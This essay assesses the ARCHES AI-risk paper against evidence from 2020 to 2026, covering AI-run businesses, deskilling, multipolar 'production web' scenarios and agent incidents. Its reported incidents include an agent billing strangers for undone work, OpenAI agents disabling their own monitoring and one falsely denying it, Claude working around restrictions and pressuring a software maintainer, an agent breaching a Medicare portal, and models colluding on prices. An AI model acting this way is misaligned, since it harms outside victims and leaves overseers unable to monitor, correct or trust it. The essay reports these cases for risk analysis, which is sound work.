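So far AI systems have had trouble running even very small companies. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five real businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email, and the models had to work without human help. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. Claude's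 businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203. Astra's sold nothing and lost only $89 each, largely because it spent so little.

A loss in the first 77 hours is weak evidence of poor performance, since many businesses that people start would also lose money in that time, and the trial had no human competitors for comparison. Longer trials are rarer, but Andon Labs also put a Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, where human baristas did all the serving. The agent arranged permits and hired staff, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, including some setup costs.

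AI models do better at running businesses in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine business with about $15,500 on average. In real markets, the AI has to find strangers who want to buy something, which is harder to practice. Tests in real markets also show how an AI-run company might behave under pressure to earn. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), service providers blocked Qwen 3.8's emails, and the model then billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices. The seven businesses earned nothing in 72 hours, so they were nuisances rather than competitors, but a more capable system that behaved the same way would be a worse problem.

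### Whether AI makes people less able

People could become enfeebled even while they kept their jobs and votes. ARCHES gives the example of a world in which machines do most or all of the work, and suggests that weakened people might mismanage older dangerous technologies as well as AI.

Critch and Krueger wanted society to agree on measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills, and to keep tracking them along with physical health, so that a widespread decline would be noticed. They complained that most research on how the internet and other media affect people was observational, which made it hard to identify causes. Since then researchers have run several experiments with AI, though many measure something milder than enfeeblement.

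The mildest effect is that people put less effort into a task. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, which is roughly what one would expect when a machine does part of the work. Only 18 people returned for a final session in which they switched methods, too few to show a lasting effect.

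A more serious problem is that students can learn less when they practice with AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with a standard chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but when the students took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not significantly change exam scores. The harm therefore came from how the students used AI, and changing the chatbot's design largely removed it.

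Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Engineers who asked it to explain concepts did much better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code, but the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

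These students and engineers failed to gain a skill, but the best-known evidence that people can lose one they already have comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

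A drop of six percentage points matters a great deal to patients, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a heavier workload or a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks of working unaided, as people often do with a skill they have neglected. A decline that practice can reverse is much less dangerous than a permanent one, provided that somebody notices it.

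A loss of skills caused by AI would be hard to detect across a whole population. Large international surveys measure literacy and numeracy, but scores were falling before chatbots became common. In PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The OECD's survey of adults in 2022 and 2023 found that literacy had improved over the previous decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark. If AI now lowered the scores of a third of students by six points each, the average would fall by two points, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from the existing decline and the effects of school closures during the pandemic. There is also no comparable country without AI to serve as a control.

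These surveys could therefore reveal a large decline but not show that AI had caused it. To establish the cause, researchers would need to repeat the same tests in places that introduced AI at different times, or assign access to AI at random and follow people for years. No international surveys of comparable size measure attention span or working memory, which are also on ARCHES' list.

National averages could also miss a decline in skills among the people who matter most to ARCHES' argument, those who manage hazardous technology. Software production, for example, depends on experienced people who can judge AI-written code, and they usually learned by writing code as juniors. If companies hire fewer juniors and those juniors let AI do the work, there may be too few competent reviewers in ten years, even if average adult literacy and numeracy don't fall.

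## Whether the danger lies in one AI system or in many serving many people

Reviewers who check an AI system's work can catch its mistakes, but they are less likely to notice problems that arise between different companies' systems when each is doing roughly what its owner asked. Critch and Krueger expected such problems to grow because they doubted that a powerful system would stay the only one of its kind, or under one owner's control, for long.

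Their multiplicity thesis holds that once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will soon have reasons to seek a share of control over it or to reproduce what it does. They describe four pathways:

1. Outsiders seek to own or share control of the system because it can have such large effects.
2. The creators disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter.
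3. The creators sell copies.
4. Rival researchers see what the system can do and build their own.

This claim is modest because it is about incentives and leaves open who will succeed in acting on them. It is also about systems at or near prepotence, so cases from the past six years can only show whether the same incentives operate when the stakes are lower.

### The four pathways since 2020

The clearest case of outsiders seeking control came in June 2026. A US executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing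 System* (2026), the law and national security publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The government had gained the power to stop a model, which is much less control than having a say in how the model behaves.

Disagreement among creators has worked differently from what ARCHES described. Critch and Krueger expected it to leave several people arguing over one system, but when Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff disagreed with the company about its direction, they left and founded Anthropic in 2021. The new company later built its own family of models.

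OpenAI announced its first commercial product, access to GPT-3 over the internet, on 11 June 2020, the date on ARCHES' title page. Selling access differs from selling copies because the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can cut customers off. That is why an order to a single company could take two models away from everybody.

A government that controls a capability through the companies that have it loses that control once another developer replicates the capability and publishes the weights. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, and published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. In December 2026 the best models with published weights are again Chinese, and they trail the leading models by some months.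 A government therefore has months to exercise this kind of control, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

All four forces have operated, but not in the order the thesis implies. Critch and Krueger put effective delegation first and its spread second. GPT-3 was sold before it could reliably follow a simple instruction, and AI agents are now widely used even though their developers keep finding that they exceed their instructions. In the thesis's defense, the public adopted language models in large numbers only after preference training had made them easier to instruct, but that was a small step forward in delegation.

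Critch explained the timing better in 2021, arguing that developers deploy a system once its reliability passes a threshold. He expected them to require only enough reliability "to maintain or increase each stakeholder's competitive advantage", far less than a world full of such systems would need to be safe.

The order matters because the more hopeful of the two outlooks in ARCHES assumes that people already have reliable AI systems. They could then use ordinary diplomacy to agree on how to use them, much as governments agreed in 1987 to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. If unreliable systems spread first, people have to make them reliable and agree on how to use them at the same time. The gloomier outlook uses the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped send the US stock market into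 a sudden plunge. Critch and Krueger declined to choose between the two outlooks and recommended preparing for the worse one.

### Why Critch thought aligning single systems was not enough

Critch soon became less neutral. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, posted in November 2020, he wrote that about half his motivation was concern that progress on alignment, which usually meant aligning one system with one person, would not keep humanity safe. He rated ten research areas on a ten-point scale for how much they would help with existential safety and for how neglected they were or would be. He called the scores entirely subjective. Six of the areas are shown below. "Zero" means that the research need not involve any human whom the system serves.

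| Research area | Humans/systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Training systems to interact with one another | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability (seeing how a system works inside) | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
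| Computational social choice (combining many people's wishes) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The scores do not rise consistently with the number of parties. Interpretability shares the top score although it concerns one person and one system, while research on many interacting systems scores only 2. Critch thought companies would mostly use that research to deploy fleets of fast machines, and that machines which cooperate well with each other might exclude people.

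Critch favored work that makes regulation feasible. If a technique for meeting some public demand is ten years away, a company can credibly say that the demand is impossible to meet, but lawmakers can require a technique that researchers have already published. Preference learning, by contrast, teaches a system what its users want, which companies would pay for anyway. Critch made a similar point about robustness, arguing that progress on it mostly leads to earlier releases and does little to make the released systems more reliable.

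He also calculated that if people carry out an AI operation a million times, each operation must be about 99.99994 percent safe for us to be just 55 percent sure that none causes a disaster. The calculation treats the operations as independent, which isn't true of copies of the same model, but the flaws they share are hardly more reassuring. A developer who tests one system a thousand times learns little about the safety of a million uses.

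In 2011, Critch had come to believe that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, which most AI researchers considered premature. He now had the same feeling that preference learning and alignment in the narrow sense would take off in the 2020s and 2030s, and he warned that alignment researchers would in turn dismiss the social problems that followed as too early to think about.

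The first part of this prediction came true within about two years, when preference learning turned language models into ChatGPT. It is probably the best prediction in any of the writing around ARCHES. His score of 1 for helpfulness is harder to defend, because developers use the same training to make models refuse dangerous requests, and the failures of 2026 suggest that getting one system to do what one company wants is still far from solved.

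### The production web

ARCHES had only sketched how a machine economy might escape human control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch described a detailed scenario. Companies adopt AI "management assistants", and managers find that the software can do nearly all their work. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. People receive generous retirement packages and very cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time everybody agrees the web is not serving humanity, its facilities are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

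Critch told several versions of the story to show that rearranging its parts does not change the ending. In the later versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves, whereas in the first version companies bypassed them. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person usually catches up. Similarly, making one company's AI safe would not help much if a competitor took over its role.

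In the comments under the post, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the management assistants were misaligned with their owners in the ordinary sense. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, made the same objection in detail. He asked why a company would maximize production if its AI was working for the shareholders. An aligned AI chief executive, he argued, would see the disaster coming as well as anyone and would explain it to the board. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

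Christiano also doubted that competition could squeeze out human values quickly. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99 percent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human welfare. He estimated that the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the loss is smaller, roughly a third. Either way, keeping people alive and comfortable is cheap for a very rich economy.

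Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model, added that a few governments control most of the world's wealth and weapons. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone was about to die, he argued, there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement, and they would have the power to enforce it. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice.

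Critch's main reply was that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, the automated chief executive at first checks in with its board. The board finds the meetings slow and tells it to go ahead without them, because rival boards have done the same. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can get them to. A system that gets 99.99 percent of its decisions right still gets about a hundred in a million wrong, and nobody is checking for those errors any more. Asked whether cooperation was the real problem, Critch answered that the problem was failing to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it requires being good at both cooperation and alignment.

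Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants to be a central example of misalignment. About a week after Critch posted his account of such a future, Christiano posted his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar in many ways. In it, people respond to each small disaster with another patch, until the systems seize the sensors that people use to check on them. But Christiano denied that these were helpful systems whose interactions kept them from helping.

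Part of the dispute, then, is about a word, and the rest is about which failure is easier to fix. Christiano seems to have the stronger case on extinction, since humanity would avoid it even if companies kept only their shareholders alive. His argument is much less reassuring for people who own no shares, whose position would depend on taxes and votes, as *Gradual Disempowerment* later stressed. In an admiring review of the post, a reader pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel, which challenges an assumption in the story that neither man examined closely.

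Critch's estimates have moved toward his critics' view. In the 2021 discussion, he put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 percent or less. The single-power outcome was therefore less than a quarter of the two combined. In his 2024 estimate, losing control of one of the first systems made up about two-fifths of the total (35 percentage points of 85). The categories do not match exactly, but he clearly became much more worried about single systems.

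### Failures between agents and failures of single agents

Researchers have since studied teams of AI agents at work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined records of such teams attempting programming, mathematics and other tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it. A larger share came from poor design or instructions, and the rest from inadequate checking of the result. Most of these would count as ordinary engineering failures.

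*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations. On tasks where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Agents that worked separately multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator. These figures are probably out of date, because developers now successfully use large teams of agents on difficult problems. A more lasting limitation is that every team in both studies worked for one user, which is single/multi delegation, whereas Critch was concerned about agents that serve competing interests.

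A closer test is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which language models set prices for rival sellers in a simulated market. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet the models settled on prices above the competitive level. Both sides of the 2021 argument can cite this result, because the models served their owners, as Christiano expected of aligned systems, while customers paid more. High prices are, however, a far smaller harm than the loss of breathable air.

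The incidents that alarmed people in 2026 mostly involved agents working for a single organization. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

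Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident during an exercise in July, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and it found no resulting harm. It replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce the rate of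 attacks, although the same model, when asked separately, often called such an attack harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Taken at face value, this evidence favors Kosoy and Christiano. The failures with victims outside the laboratory came from single systems that did not do what their developers wanted, while teams of agents mostly wasted effort. But failures of single systems are easier to detect, because a company can read its own agents' logs, and nobody has a record of what happens between the agents of a thousand different companies. Regulators needed months to reconstruct the flash crash, even though it took place on exchanges that record every trade. Harmful interactions between AI agents could already be fairly common without anyone having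 documented them.

### Incidents before release

Several of these incidents took place in tests or in internal use, so they do not fit ARCHES well, because its Tier 1 risks are all deployment events. The nearest match is involuntary deployment by a running system that makes its own release a goal. That does not appear to have happened in the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute described in October. The agents in those cases went too far in pursuing tasks that people had given them.

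The match is also imperfect because in most of the October cases the developers had misjudged how their models would behave, which looks more like unrecognized misalignment on a small scale. None of the systems was prepotent, and people could stop them.

ARCHES did not anticipate how little the moment of release would come to matter. In 2020, a model being tested generally could not affect anyone outside the organization testing it. An agent with a browser and internet access can do so on its first day of testing, and a company may use a model internally for weeks before offering it to customers. Safeguards that begin at release come too late to cover testing or internal use.

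### Who shares control

If many people will want a say in a powerful system, ways of giving them one would help. One of the research directions in ARCHES was "shareable execution control", meaning techniques that let several parties jointly control whether and how a system runs. Critch and Krueger hoped that shared oversight would weaken the incentive to race and restrain any one party's risk-taking.

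Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The US testing framework offers early access, but in November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). This secrecy does little to reassure the other parties who want a share in oversight.

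Researchers have made less progress on letting many people instruct one system. In the most direct attempt, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles that Anthropic then used to train a model. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias. This was an experiment, and Anthropic decided how to use the votes in training. No leading model is publicly known to require the consent of several independent parties before it can run.

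Shared oversight also depends on people being able to discuss the risk sensibly. ARCHES warned that the subject could become politicized like climate change, where a person's party predicts their view of the evidence. There are signs of this in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

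Yet the parties have not split over AI as they did over climate. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Trump's position has also shifted. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The debate is noisy, but the old worry that extinction risk would sound too much like science fiction to discuss in public has largely passed.

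A more serious obstacle has been late information. ARCHES discusses secrecy only as something researchers might adopt to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, and does not consider that outsiders might not hear about failures. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it in September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, the people responsible for the portal could not have joined any discussion of the risk, even if everyone was prepared to be reasonable.
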